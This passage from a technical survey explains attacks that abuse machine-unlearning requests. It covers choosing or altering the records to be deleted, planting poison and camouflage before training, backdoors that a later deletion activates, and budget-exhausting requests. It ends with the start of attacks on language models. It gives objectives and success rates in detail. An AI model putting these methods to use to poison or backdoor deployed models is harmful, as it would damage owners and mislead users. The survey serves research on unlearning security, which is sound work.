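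Another honest mistake is asking a model to forget something it never learned. People who request deletion usually can't see what the model knows about them. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this mistake by teaching a language model ten facts about each of 20 invented authors, using questions and answers. They then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent on five of the known facts per author, and in a separate run on those five plus five facts that the model had never seen. The table gives the average probability that the model assigned to the words of the right answers, and how closely its own answers matched them, where 1 is a perfect match.

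| Request | Facts to forget, probability | Other authors, probability | Other authors, match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.991 |
| Known facts only | 0.312 | 0.658 | 0.640 |
| Known and unknown facts | 0.292 | 0.412 | 0.609 |

Adding the unknown facts hardly improved the forgetting, but it lowered the probability of correct answers about other authors from 0.658 to 0.412. It did much less damage to the model's written answers. They had already become far worse after the request to forget known facts, so most of the damage to them came from gradient ascent on a valid forget set.

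Kim and colleagues explain the extra damage with an approximation for one small step of gradient ascent:

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta') - L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \approx \eta \, \langle \nabla L_{\text{forget}},\, \nabla L_{\text{retain}} \rangle$$

The inner product on the right is large when the gradients of the forget set and the retain set point the same way. The two gradients overlapped little for facts the model had memorised, but much more throughout the unlearning for facts it had never seen. According to the researchers, the model has no specific memory of an unseen fact to remove, so the update disturbs what the model uses for everything else.

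Huang and colleagues' attacker deliberately looks for the same thing. The altered photographs are also records that the model never saw. The approximation fits that attack less well, because its single step is large and the gradient of the retain loss starts close to zero. But the approximation suggests why an owner's model may suffer a mild version of the damage even without an attacker.

These studies make it likely that gradient ascent is fragile enough to be an easy target. But fragility alone doesn't account for the damage, because unaltered photographs did little harm at the same learning rate. It is still unclear how much of the harm comes from optimising the changes rather than from changing the photographs at all. Huang and colleagues compare their altered images with the originals, not with images that carry equally large random noise. Qian and colleagues did test random noise,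 and it had almost no effect with the first-order update, their closest method to gradient ascent.

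## Choosing which genuine records to delete

If the owner unlearns its own stored copies, altered photographs have no effect, and the attacker can only choose which genuine records to delete. Those records all pass a membership check.

### Turning a yes-or-no choice into a search

An attacker with access to 100 records can form about $10^{30}$ different forget sets, far too many to try. Zhao and colleagues give each accessible record $z_p$ a variable $\omega_p$, which is 1 if the attacker requests its deletion and 0 if not. A variable with only two values has no gradient to follow. They therefore let $\omega_p$ take any value from 0 to 1 and pass it through a steep S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

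$$s(\omega) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\varphi(2\omega - 1)}}$$

The constant $\varphi$ sets the steepness of the curve. With $\varphi = 10$, the curve maps 0.4 to 0.12, 0.6 to 0.88 and 1 to almost exactly 1.

In their main example, the owner uses the second-order update. For $P$ accessible records, the attacker simulates

$$\theta' = \theta^* + H^{-1} \sum_{p=1}^{P} s(\omega_p)\, \nabla \ell(z_p, \theta^*)$$

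so a record with $s(\omega_p) = 0.88$ contributes 88% of what it would contribute if the owner deleted it. When the search ends, the attacker requests the deletion of every record with $\omega_p \ge 0.5$ and leaves the others alone.

A steep curve keeps most weights close to 0 or 1, so this final rounding changes little. But a steeper curve is also flatter at its ends. With $\varphi = 10$, the slope is 5 at $\omega = 0.5$ and less than 0.001 at $\omega = 1$, so the search seldom reverses a choice once a weight is close to 0 or 1.

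The gradient gives each record a score. If $v$ is the gradient of the attack loss at the new parameters, then raising $\omega_p$ slightly changes that loss in proportion to

$$v^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z_p, \theta^*)$$

A negative score means that deleting the record lowers this loss, which is what the attacker wants. The attacker can solve $Hu = v$ once per round and take the dot product of $u$ with each record's gradient, which requires much less computation than simulating every deletion separately.

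In the one-parameter model with records 2, 4 and 9, deleting the 2 raises $\theta$ by 1, deleting the 4 raises it by 1/3, and deleting the 9 lowers it by 4/3. An attacker who wants $\theta$ as high as possible deletes the 2 and the 4, and the update raises $\theta$ from 5 to 6.33. Retraining would raise it to 9, the only number left. The approximate method does less harm than retraining here because it again stops short of the new minimum.

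### How often selection works

Zhao and colleagues tried to make classifiers give particular test records a label the attacker chose. As in the bird attack, the attack loss is a gap between the model's scores for different labels. The table compares their attacks' success rates with those of random deletions on the diabetes surveys and CIFAR-10.

| Unlearning method | Diabetes, random (%) | Diabetes, chosen (%) | CIFAR-10, random (%) | CIFAR-10, chosen (%) |
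|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 4 | 100 | 8 | 80 |
| Second-order | 6 | 100 | 10 | 82 |
| Unrolling SGD | 4 | 100 | 6 | 78 |
| Amnesiac | 8 | 98 | 4 | 74 |
| SISA | 47 | 74 | 13 | 67 |

The attack succeeded against SISA in two thirds of attempts on CIFAR-10, even though SISA retrains exactly and the records are unaltered. On the diabetes data, random deletions succeeded in 47% of attempts, so careful selection added only 27 percentage points. When random deletions are spread over all the shards, the owner has to retrain every shard's model, which may change a borderline prediction by chance.

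In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues deleted 1% to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all from a single class. That is 500 to 2,500 images if they used the standard training set, compared with 10 to 100 in Huang and colleagues' requests. The attack's success rate rose with the number of deletions, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen images from that class had little effect.

A successful request often damaged predictions on other records too. After finding one, Zhao and colleagues checked its effect on the test records most similar to the target, as measured in the network's last internal layer. For groups of 50, the same request still succeeded in 100% of cases on the diabetes data with unrolling SGD, and in 85% on CIFAR-10 with amnesiac unlearning. It succeeded somewhat less often on groups of randomly chosen test records, but still did on many of them. An attacker who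 wants a single error may therefore cause many others, which makes the attack more harmful and easier to notice.

Redundant training data gave the model some protection. The researchers grouped similar training records into clusters and kept either 10% or 50% of each cluster. Deleting the same number of important records did more harm when they had kept only 10%, presumably because fewer similar records remained for the model to learn from.

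### Tampering with a stream of requests

The attacker in Zhao and colleagues' sequential attack, who tampers with other people's requests as they arrive, can't return to one after letting it pass. The researchers model this as a Markov decision process, a standard description of repeated choices in which the next situation depends only on the current one and the action taken. It has four main parts:

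- The state is the current model $\theta_t$ together with the incoming request $u_t$, which asks the owner to add, delete or modify a record.
- The action is a small change $a_t$ to the record in the request, and a variable $k_t$ records whether the attacker makes it (1) or does nothing (0).
- The transition is the owner's update followed by the arrival of the next request, which the attacker cannot predict.
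- The cost is the squared distance between the updated model and a target model $\theta_{\text{tar}}$ that the attacker would like the owner to end up with.

The attacker tries to keep down the total

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \lVert \theta_{t+1} - \theta_{\text{tar}} \rVert^2 + \sum_t k_t$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount that gives later steps less weight. The second sum charges the attacker for each request it alters, since constant tampering would attract suspicion.

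To choose the actions, the attacker trains a separate neural network with DDPG, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for actions that vary continuously. Given the model and the request, this network outputs a change and a probability of using it, and the attacker makes the change if the probability is at least 0.5. The attacker doesn't know what requests people tend to send and has to estimate this from those that have already arrived. Zhao and colleagues prove that a wrong estimate weakens the attack by an amount at most proportional to the estimate's error, again for strongly convex losses.

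The experiments tested the attack on sequences of 300 requests, using synthetic data, the Adult census data and the handwritten digits 1 and 7. The owner used first-order unlearning, and the target model came from the static attack. The attack moved the model steadily closer to the target, but random tampering and ordinary requests did not. Altering only some of the requests gave almost the same result.

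These experiments measure the distance between parameters, not the model's errors, so they are weaker evidence of harm than the static results. The attacker has to intercept requests and also read the current parameters before each update. If the attacker turns a deletion into a modification, a membership check would not catch it, because the original record is genuine. But the person who requested the deletion would find the altered record if they could later inspect the data.

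### Ten genuine photographs

Huang and colleagues used a much simpler search to choose the records. They assumed that the owner finds the stored images closest to those in the deletion request and unlearns them. They drew 3,000 random forget sets of each size from the CIFAR-10 training images and unlearned each one with gradient ascent. The worst ten-image set left the model with an error of 30.9% on the retain set, compared with 3.8% for a normal set, and larger sets did less damage.

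This is a random search, which requires a copy of the model to test the sets on but no gradients. There are about $10^{40}$ ways to choose ten images from 50,000, and 3,000 draws cover almost none of them, so a directed search like Zhao and colleagues' would probably find more damaging sets. The 30.9% is therefore a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do by selection. It is far below the damage from altered images, which lowered the same model's accuracy by about 91 points on average.

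Ordinary users could also do this much damage by accident. Because the sets were random, about one in 3,000 requests to delete ten arbitrary images would do it, and an owner who handled many small requests with these settings would eventually get one.

### How far retraining can move a convex model

All this damage could come from the approximate unlearning or from the loss of the records themselves. For some simple models, Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on the second kind:

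$$\lVert \theta^*_D - \theta^*_{D \setminus D_f} \rVert \le \frac{2L\,|D_f|}{MN}$$

Here $D$ is the training set, $D_f$ is the forget set, and $N$ and $|D_f|$ are the numbers of records in them. The left side is the distance between the parameters that minimise the loss on $D$ and those that minimise it on $D$ without $D_f$. $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss on a record, so moving the parameters by some distance changes that loss by at most $L$ times the distance. $M$ measures strong convexity, the least curvature of the loss in any direction.

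To prove the bound, let $r$ be the distance on its left side. The total loss on all $N$ records has curvature of at least $MN$, so moving from its minimum to the retrained parameters raises it by at least $\tfrac{1}{2}MNr^2$. The loss on the retained records does not rise, because the retrained parameters minimize it, so the whole rise must come from the deleted records. Their combined loss can rise by at most $L|D_f|r$. Therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}MNr^2 \le L|D_f|r$, and dividing by $\tfrac{1}{2}MNr$ gives the bound.

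Suppose $N = 50{,}000$ and $L = 1$. The table gives the largest possible movement for two values of $M$. In a linear classifier, $M$ often comes from a penalty on large coefficients.

| Records deleted | $M = 0.1$ | $M = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 200 |

With $L = 1$, these numbers also limit how much the loss on any single record can rise. Under the stronger penalty, the worst ten deletions can raise it by at most 0.004. Under the weaker penalty, the bound for 100 deletions is already too large to be reassuring.

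The bound holds for every choice of genuine records, even a malicious one, because the argument doesn't depend on the requester's motive. But it assumes that the owner reaches the new minimum. Gradient ascent can go far past it, and altered records can make an approximate update produce parameters that retraining would never produce. The two conditions on the loss can both hold only if the parameters stay within a bounded region, because a strongly convex loss otherwise becomes steeper without limit. For the one-parameter model, with $\theta$ between 2 and 9, $L$ is 14 and $M$ is 2, so the bound for one deletion is about 4.7, while the largest actual change is 2.

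The theorem does not cover neural networks because their losses are not convex and have many minima. If the forget set is empty, the bound implies that retraining gives exactly the same parameters, but two training runs of a neural network on identical data normally produce different parameters.

Even in a convex model, a small change in the parameters can flip a prediction close to the decision boundary. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the smallest set of training records whose removal would change a given prediction. They estimated each record's effect instead of retraining for every combination, and could often find a relatively small set for simple convex text classifiers. They intended the method to help people contest a decision by showing that it rested on a few wrongly labelled or irrelevant records, but an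 attacker could submit the same list as a deletion request.

### Harm under exact retraining

Retraining a neural network without some of its data usually has little effect on its overall accuracy. Jasiorski and colleagues found that accuracy fell negligibly even when they retrained without a random 30% of the training data. Huang and colleagues drew 500 random forget sets of each size and retrained without each one. The damage increased slightly with the size of the set, because a larger deletion leaves less data to learn from. With gradient ascent, the smallest sets did the most harm instead.

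They also compared two requests to delete 25 images of handwritten digits. One contained images from a single class, and the other contained the images with the "worst logits", presumably those the model handled least well. Before either request, the model classified 99.02% of test images correctly.

| Images deleted | Retraining (%) | Fisher unlearning (%) | Influence unlearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
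| 25 from one class | 98.87 | 84.36 | 90.16 |
| 25 with the worst logits | 98.72 | 78.19 | 11.71 |

Influence unlearning is a form of the second-order update that uses an approximate inverse Hessian. Choosing different images lowered accuracy after influence unlearning by 78 points, but accuracy after retraining by only 0.15 points. Fisher unlearning mainly adds noise to a deep network's parameters, which may be why the choice of images mattered less for that method. Both methods depend heavily on their settings, and Jasiorski and colleagues report that less careful settings often ruined the model anyway. Still, losing these 25 images as training data caused almost none of the damage.

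Individual predictions are much less secure. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and recorded how strongly each network favoured the correct label for every test image. For each test image, they then fitted a linear formula that gives every training image a weight and predicts the result of training on any subset by adding up the weights of the images in it. For half of the test images, they could make the model predict the wrong label by deleting fewer than 200 of the training images that the prediction depended on most, or 0.4% of the training set. When they mislabelled training images instead of deleting them, 35 per test image were enough.

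Such an attack would pass a membership check and would work even if the model were perfectly retrained. It doesn't require the target model's parameters, because the weights describe how a type of network learns from the data in general. The attacker needs the whole training set and a lot of computing power. At the speed Ilyas and colleagues report, training 300,000 networks takes about a week on a machine with eight A100 processors. The attacker also needs the right to delete those 200 images, which tend to look like the target and show the same kind of object. In an ordinary dataset, they would belong to many different people.

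Newer methods could make the search more precise. *MAGIC* (2025) estimates how deletions would affect a specific training run by computing gradients through the training process. Its predictions almost perfectly matched the results of retraining without a random 1% of the data. The estimates might be less accurate for a set chosen to do harm than for a random one, but an attacker could check a promising set by retraining once without it. Jasiorski and colleagues conclude that exact unlearning is very resistant to an attacker who knows nothing about the system, and that its resistance to stronger attackers is hard to assess.

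### Widening the gap between groups

Selection can also target fairness. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Fairness in Educational Data Mining*, attacked models that predict students' results. Their attacker looks for deletions that maximise

$$L_{\text{fair}} - \lambda L_{\text{train}}$$

where $L_{\text{fair}}$ measures how differently the updated model scores students from two groups who had the same actual result, $L_{\text{train}}$ is the ordinary loss on the remaining data, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The second term is there to keep the model accurate, so that the owner doesn't notice. The search again uses a weight for each record and several random starts.

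The researchers measured the gap between male and female students by equalized odds, averaged over the two kinds of error. For a logistic regression model on data about 649 students, the attack increased this gap by about 210%, from 0.036 to roughly 0.11, while random deletions increased it by less than 10%. With so few students, a handful of changed predictions can move the gap by several percentage points.

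Accuracy in that case fell only from 91.5% to 90.1%. It fell further in other tests, although the researchers describe their attack as preserving accuracy. On a dataset of 480 students, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 82.6% to 76.0%, and a small neural network lost about six points on a dataset of more than 21,000. An owner who compared the model before and after unlearning would probably notice drops of that size.

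### Thinning out the data around a target

*Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* selects records to delete in preparation for a later evasion attack. The attack targets photographs that the model classifies correctly even after an attacker adds faint noise. Many of the models had learned this resistance through adversarial training, in which the owner trains on deliberately perturbed images. Adversarial training relies heavily on having enough training data near each photograph.

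The attacker deletes genuine training images that resemble the target, leaving the target in a sparse region of the data. The attacker also favors images that lie in the direction the later noise will push the target, because those images kept the model's prediction stable there. This is more effective than deleting only the nearest images.

With 100 deletions for each target, noise of at most 8 brightness levels per pixel made an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model misclassify the image in about 88% of attempts. Deleting the nearest neighbours was clearly less effective, and random deletions were less effective still. Against SISA, 50 deletions per target gave a success rate of about 66% with one of the evasion methods, so exact retraining did not prevent this attack either. The attack is demanding, however, because the attacker uses up to 100 deletions on one photograph and must still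 control the image that the model later receives.

### Exposing other people's data

Chosen deletions can also harm people who didn't request deletion. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a published median. Suppose five people contribute the salaries 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and the data owner publishes the median, 40. The person who earns 60 then asks for deletion. If the owner recomputes the median and takes the lower of the two middle values, the new median is 30, which is another person's exact salary.

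A median reveals someone's data even without deletions, so Cohen and colleagues also construct a task that an algorithm can perform once with strong privacy protection. Some records are placeholders, and their number determines which questions about the other records the algorithm must answer. An attacker who owns the placeholders deletes them one at a time, collects the new answers after each perfect retraining, and reconstructs almost the whole dataset. The number of placeholders needed grows with the size of the dataset, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly. The task is artificial, and the attack harms privacy, not the model's accuracy. Cohen and colleagues propose a different requirement for unlearning: someone who sees every updated output should learn nothing about the remaining records beyond what the first output and the deleted records reveal. A published sum meets this requirement,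 because anyone can compute the updated sum by subtracting the deleted values from the first one, but an exact median does not.

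## Planting records before training and deleting them later

An attacker who can add records to the training data can design them instead of having to choose among genuine ones. The later deletion request still passes a membership check because the records were in the training set. But the attacker has to act before the owner trains the model, so they usually have to prepare the records on a surrogate model.

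In the one-parameter model, training on the genuine records 2, 4 and 9 gives $\theta = 5$. Suppose an attacker plants two more records, 30 and −20. The average of all five is still 5, so the owner notices nothing. The attacker then asks the owner to delete the −20. Even if the owner retrains from scratch, $\theta$ moves to 11.25.

### Hiding one planted group behind another

In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues (2022) carry out this attack on image classifiers. The attacker picks a photograph and a wrong label for it, then prepares poison images and camouflage images. The poison images cause the model to give the photograph the wrong label, and the camouflage images cancel that effect until they are deleted.

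1. The attacker adds both groups to the training data.
2. The owner trains on everything, and the model classifies the chosen photograph correctly.
3. The attacker asks the owner to delete the camouflage images.
4. The owner retrains without them, and the model now gives the photograph the wrong label.

All the planted images keep their correct labels, and no pixel changes by more than 16 brightness levels.

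To design the poison, the attacker trains a model on clean data and computes the gradient that the chosen photograph $x_t$ would produce with the wrong label $y_{\text{wrong}}$. The attacker then adjusts the poison images until their combined gradient points the same way, by minimising

$$1 - \cos\Big(\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t, y_{\text{wrong}}),\; \sum_i \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i + \Delta_i, y_i)\Big)$$

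where $\Delta_i$ is the change to image $x_i$. For the camouflage, the attacker trains again with the poison included and matches the gradient for the correct label instead. Matching gradients at one fixed set of parameters saves the attacker from having to differentiate through a whole training run.

The attacker can make the cancellation exact in the simple case where the labels are $+1$ and $-1$ and the loss is $-y f(x)$ by adding a copy of each poison image with the opposite label. The two losses sum to zero for any parameters, so the model trains as if neither image were there, but the mislabelled copies are easy to spot.

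With gradient matching, the attacker does not need wrong labels. Di and colleagues tested it on a linear classifier that separates animals from machines in CIFAR-10, using 0.2% poison and 0.4% camouflage. The whole attack worked in seven of ten runs, and accuracy hardly changed. They also tested neural networks, with 0.6% of each. Among runs in which the poison worked, the camouflage worked at least 70% of the time for four architectures but only about 30% for ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. For a ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, the poison worked in 40% of runs and the camouflage in half of those, so the full attack succeeded in 20% of runs.

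Di and colleagues argue that a low success rate doesn't protect the owner, because the attacker can test the attack privately and plant only a version that works. Ten independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. But each new run in the experiments used a different target photograph. Some photographs may be hard to attack, and an attacker who wants to target one of those would gain less from repeated attempts.

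The attacker needs to know the architecture and compute gradients on a similar trained model, for example one they train on the same data, but doesn't need the owner's parameters. The attack also worked when the owner used a different architecture from the attacker's.

The attacker can also choose when the harm begins. Di and colleagues give the example of a social media platform that filters images automatically. Someone could plant records in the filter's training data, then request their deletion just before an election so that the filter lets through a compromising picture of a politician.

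As with harmful corrections, better unlearning would not help. When an account requests a deletion, the owner could remove everything that account contributed, including the poison, but the attacker could submit the poison and the records to be deleted from different accounts.

### Triggers that a deletion switches on

A backdoor is a hidden flaw that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer whenever its input contains a trigger, such as a faint pattern. In *ReVeil* (2025), the attacker plants images containing the trigger along with camouflage images that suppress its effect, and later has the owner delete the camouflage images. The attacker can prepare both sets of images without access to the owner's model.

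Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (2024), do without the camouflage. Their attacker adds a trigger to a small number of images in the target class, too few to create a strong backdoor. After training, the attacker searches for deletions that would strengthen the trigger's effect, using an adjustable weight for each record the attacker contributed. The main version of this search requires the model's parameters. (Another version plants nothing and searches for a trigger and a set of deletions together.)

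The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with first-order unlearning. The attacker put the trigger in 1% of the training images. Before any deletion, the trigger worked 37.4% of the time, and the model classified 90.8% of clean test images correctly.

| Training data the attacker supplied | Training data deleted | Success, chosen deletions | Success, random deletions | Clean accuracy after attack |
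|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6% | 58.4% | 31.2% | 86.1% |
| 30% | 4.1% | 73.9% | 24.1% | 81.2% |
| 50% | 3.9% | 86.3% | 26.7% | 79.4% |

The best result required the attacker to have supplied half the training data, and it lowered the model's accuracy by about 11 points. An attacker without access to the model's parameters can train a surrogate on its predictions. With 40% of the training data, this gave success rates from 49% to 77%, depending on the architectures of the surrogate and the target model.

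*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and P., 2025) describes an attack that tries to hide the trigger better before the deletion. The attacker adds the trigger to images from the target class and from other classes, all with correct labels. Because the trigger appears with several labels, the model associates it only weakly with the target class. The attacker then asks the owner to delete clean versions of the triggered images from the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the deletion raised the attack's success rate from 28.3% to 78.6% with gradient ascent and to 92.7% with Fisher unlearning. The attacker designs the trigger on a surrogate model and doesn't need the owner's parameters.

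Arazzi and colleagues tested five approximate unlearning methods but not exact retraining. Retraining might weaken the attack considerably, because the triggered images from outside the target class would stay in the training data with their correct labels, and the model would still learn from them not to associate the trigger with the target.

Arazzi and colleagues also report a success rate of 83.3% for their attack, compared with 45.0% for Liu and colleagues' attack. But the 45.0% figure matches a result that Liu and colleagues obtained with the trigger in only 0.5% of the training images, while Arazzi and colleagues used about 5%. The comparison therefore doesn't establish which attack is stronger.

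### Choosing the target after training

The poison in Di and colleagues' attack matches the gradient of one photograph with one wrong label, so it is of little use against other targets. An attacker with a new target would have to plant new records and wait for the owner to train on them. Zhou and colleagues designed their attack, DDPA (Dynamic Delayed Poisoning Attack), to avoid this.

In a model with two parameters, for example, an attacker could plant three groups of records that pull the parameters equally hard in directions 120 degrees apart. The pulls cancel, so training ends with roughly the same parameters as it would have without the planted records. If the owner later deletes one group, the other two move the parameters in the direction opposite to that group's pull. By choosing how many records to have deleted from one or two groups, the attacker can move the parameters in any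 direction.

With more parameters, the triangle becomes a regular simplex, a shape whose corners are all equally far apart, such as a tetrahedron in three dimensions. If $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are the pulls of the groups, then $\sum_i v_i = 0$. To move the parameters by $\Delta w$, the attacker looks for amounts $c_i \ge 0$ to delete such that

$$\Delta w \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i v_i$$

This works only if each deletion has a predictable effect, which a non-convex loss doesn't guarantee. Zhou and colleagues therefore build the groups around records for which the loss is close to a convex approximation.

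The attack is described as able to reach arbitrary targets, but $n$ groups of records can move the model in at most $n-1$ independent directions. In one experiment, the attacker deleted 5% of the CIFAR-100 training data, or 2,500 images. Even with a separate group for each image, this would give at most 2,499 directions, while the attacked VGG-16 network has millions of parameters. The attacker can choose among many targets after training, but may be unable to reach others.

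Unlike Di and colleagues' attacker, this one needs the model's parameters, at least from a checkpoint (a saved copy), and its architecture and training process. It doesn't need anyone else's training data. The table compares the attack's success rates in that experiment with those of the best of nine other attacks for each unlearning method.

| Unlearning method | DDPA (%) | Best other attack (%) |
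|---|---|---|
| First-order | 92.0 | 89.0 |
| Second-order | 91.0 | 90.0 |
| Unrolling SGD | 88.0 | 86.9 |
| Amnesiac | 89.4 | 88.0 |
| SISA | 89.7 | 86.7 |

DDPA beat the other attacks by only one to three percentage points when those attackers knew their target in advance. Its advantage grew when they didn't know the target and had to spread their planted records over up to 20 possible classes. DDPA then reached 88.3%, while the weakest of the other attacks fell to 5.9%. These figures compare DDPA's best result with the worst of the others, but Zhou and colleagues report that the other attacks generally lost much of their success as the number of possible targets grew.

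### Records that help until someone deletes them

The planted records don't have to be harmful. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the Unlearning Usability Attack, in which the attacker contributes unusually informative images and later requests their deletion. The attacker doesn't need the model's parameters or any knowledge of the unlearning method.

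The attacker makes these images by distillation, which condenses a large dataset into a few synthetic examples. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the real images the attacker has and $\mathcal{M}$ the synthetic ones. The attacker adjusts the synthetic images to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left\lVert \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{T}} \varphi_\theta(x) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \varphi_\theta(m) \right\rVert^2$$

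Here $\varphi_\theta$ is a network that reduces an image to a shorter list of features, and the expectation averages over many settings of its parameters $\theta$. The synthetic images end up with nearly the same average features as the real ones, whichever parameters the network uses.

For CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues made ten such images per class, 0.2% of the training data. The table shows a ResNet-18's test accuracy after its owner unlearned 100 images, compared with about 90% before.

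| Unlearning method | Ordinary images (%) | Distilled from all the training data (%) | Distilled from 2% of it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 89.4 | 69.8 | 77.8 |
| First-order | 89.3 | 67.4 | 74.8 |
| Second-order | 89.6 | 57.5 | 77.6 |
| Amnesiac | 86.0 | 10.3 | 10.2 |

Ma and colleagues summarise their results by saying that deleting no more than 1% of the data lowers accuracy by up to 50%. The result for amnesiac unlearning is worse, because the model ends up no better than guessing.

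An attacker with none of the training data can distil a similar public dataset. Ma and colleagues distilled plain handwritten digits to attack a model trained on digits with colourful backgrounds. Unlearning the distilled images by gradient ascent left the model's accuracy at 74.9%, compared with 98.5% after unlearning ordinary images. With photographs from a subset of ImageNet, unlearning distilled images lowered accuracy by only six percentage points more than unlearning ordinary ones, even though the distilled images made up 1% of the data.

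When Ma and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model without any distilled images, its accuracy was 89.7%, about the same as with them. Exact retraining would therefore do almost no harm, so the damage must come from the approximate methods. A distilled image resembles thousands of real ones, so an update that raises the loss on it probably raises the loss on them too. The researchers instead attribute the damage to losing information that many ordinary images depend on, but the owner still has those images. SISA, an exact method, should therefore stop this attack, although it would not stop Di and colleagues' camouflage.

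Checking the training data for poison may not help either. Five detection methods flagged none of the distilled images, though they caught most or all of the images from standard backdoor attacks.

### Using up the owner's error budget

A planted record can also make deletion take a lot of computation without changing the model's predictions. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021) attack Guo and colleagues' certified unlearning method for linear models. Like Warnecke and colleagues' certificate, the certificate in this method uses two constants, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, to bound the difference between the unlearned model and a retrained one.

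During training, the owner adds a random term $b^\top\theta$ to the loss, where the entries of $b$ have standard deviation $\sigma$. This noise masks small errors in later deletions. For each deletion, the owner makes a fast second-order update $\Delta\theta$, which leaves the gradient on the remaining data slightly different from zero. The owner can't let these errors build up indefinitely, and so keeps a running upper bound $\beta$ on the size of the leftover gradient:

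$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \gamma\, \lVert X\rVert\, \lVert\Delta\theta\rVert\, \lVert X\Delta\theta\rVert$$

$X$ is the matrix of remaining records, and $\gamma$ limits how quickly the curvature of the loss can change. The owner must retrain from scratch, and reset $\beta$ to zero, once it exceeds

$$\beta_{\text{trigger}} = \frac{\sigma\epsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln(3/(2\delta))}}$$

With the usual settings in the experiments, $\epsilon = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-4}$ and $\sigma = 10$, this budget is about 2.28.

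The attacker wants each deletion to use up as much of the budget as possible. Before training, the attacker slightly alters the features of some records, keeping their labels, so that removing them will require a large update. Maximising $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$ alone works nearly as well as maximising the whole term added to $\beta$. A further shortcut, which treats the model as unaffected by the planted records, cut the attack's preparation time from about 39 seconds to 9. The owner then handled about eight deletions before retraining, compared with seven under the full attack.

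The next table shows how many deletions the owner completed, on average, before first having to retrain, and what share of 500 deletions triggered retraining. In the first measurement, the planted records made up less than 1% of the training data.

| Data | Before retraining, ordinary | Before retraining, planted | Triggering retraining, ordinary | Triggering retraining, planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
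| Digits 0 to 9 | 71.6 | 18.5 | 1.27% | 4.43% |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 132 | 8.15 | 0.66% | 7.69% |
| Clothing images | 119 | 38.9 | 0.78% | 2.18% |
| Movement-sensor data | 42.2 | 8.95 | 2.37% | 9.37% |

The models' initial accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so testing their predictions would not reveal the attack. Guo and colleagues had found that retraining takes about 1,000 times as long as a fast update. At that ratio, an average deletion from the classifier of 3s and 8s would take as long as about 8 fast updates with ordinary records and 78 with planted ones. The attack makes deletion take roughly ten times as long, but this is still much faster than retraining every time.

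Some settings gave the owner much less of an advantage. With $\sigma = 1$ and the same penalty on large coefficients, 53.6% of planted deletions triggered retraining. The owner can raise the noise or the penalty to make retraining rarer, but this usually lowers accuracy. With $\sigma = 10$ and ten times the penalty, only 0.13% of planted deletions triggered retraining, but the model's accuracy before the attack was 92.6% instead of 95.5%.

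The attacker gained almost nothing from seeing the model's parameters and the real training data. On the ten digits, an attacker who knew only the architecture and had similar data forced the first retraining after 19.0 deletions, compared with 18.5 for the white-box attacker. On the 3s and 8s together, the attacker with less access needed 7.88 deletions and the white-box attacker needed 8.15.

An unlearning method that always takes the same number of steps would be immune to the slowdown. Marchant and colleagues warn that planted records could still prevent proper erasure or leave the model in an unpredictable state.

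## Attacks on language models

Most research on harmful deletion requests concerns classifiers. A language model predicts text one token at a time, so gradient ascent makes it less likely to produce the texts in the forget set.

### What changes with text

Tokens are discrete, so the attacker can't adjust them slightly and has to search over possible tokens or choose which genuine texts to delete.

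Model size also rules out some methods. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Simulating a long unlearning run requires several copies of the parameters, each taking 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Attackers therefore look for approximations that use only the current model.

In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that users submit only a name or a short description, such as "Taylor Swift", when they request unlearning. The provider then asks the model repeatedly about that person and keeps the items that recur in its answers. From these, the provider generates the questions and answers to unlearn, along with a second set about related people that the model should retain. The researchers argue that such requests are easier to audit. An attacker has no records to alter, because users supply none,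 but can still choose the names.

### Matching gradients instead of simulating the update

Chen and colleagues want a reasoning model to give a wrong answer and an explanation that supports it. Whether an answer is wrong and whether an explanation is coherent are yes-or-no questions, which have no gradient. So for each target question, the researchers prepare a wrong answer with reasoning that leads to it, and try to make the model more likely to produce that text.

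A long explanation weakens this objective, because most of its tokens have little to do with the conclusion. The attacker adds a second term that raises the probability of a few influential words and lowers the probability of words that support the opposite conclusion. For example, to turn a negative film review into a positive one, the attacker might favour words such as "exciting" and "excellent".

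Let $J(\theta)$ be the combined objective, which is higher when the model is closer to what the attacker wants. Suppose the owner takes one small step of gradient ascent on the chosen records $s_i$, where $\omega_i$ is 1 for a chosen record and 0 for any other. The approximation that Kim and colleagues applied to the retain loss also gives the change in this objective:

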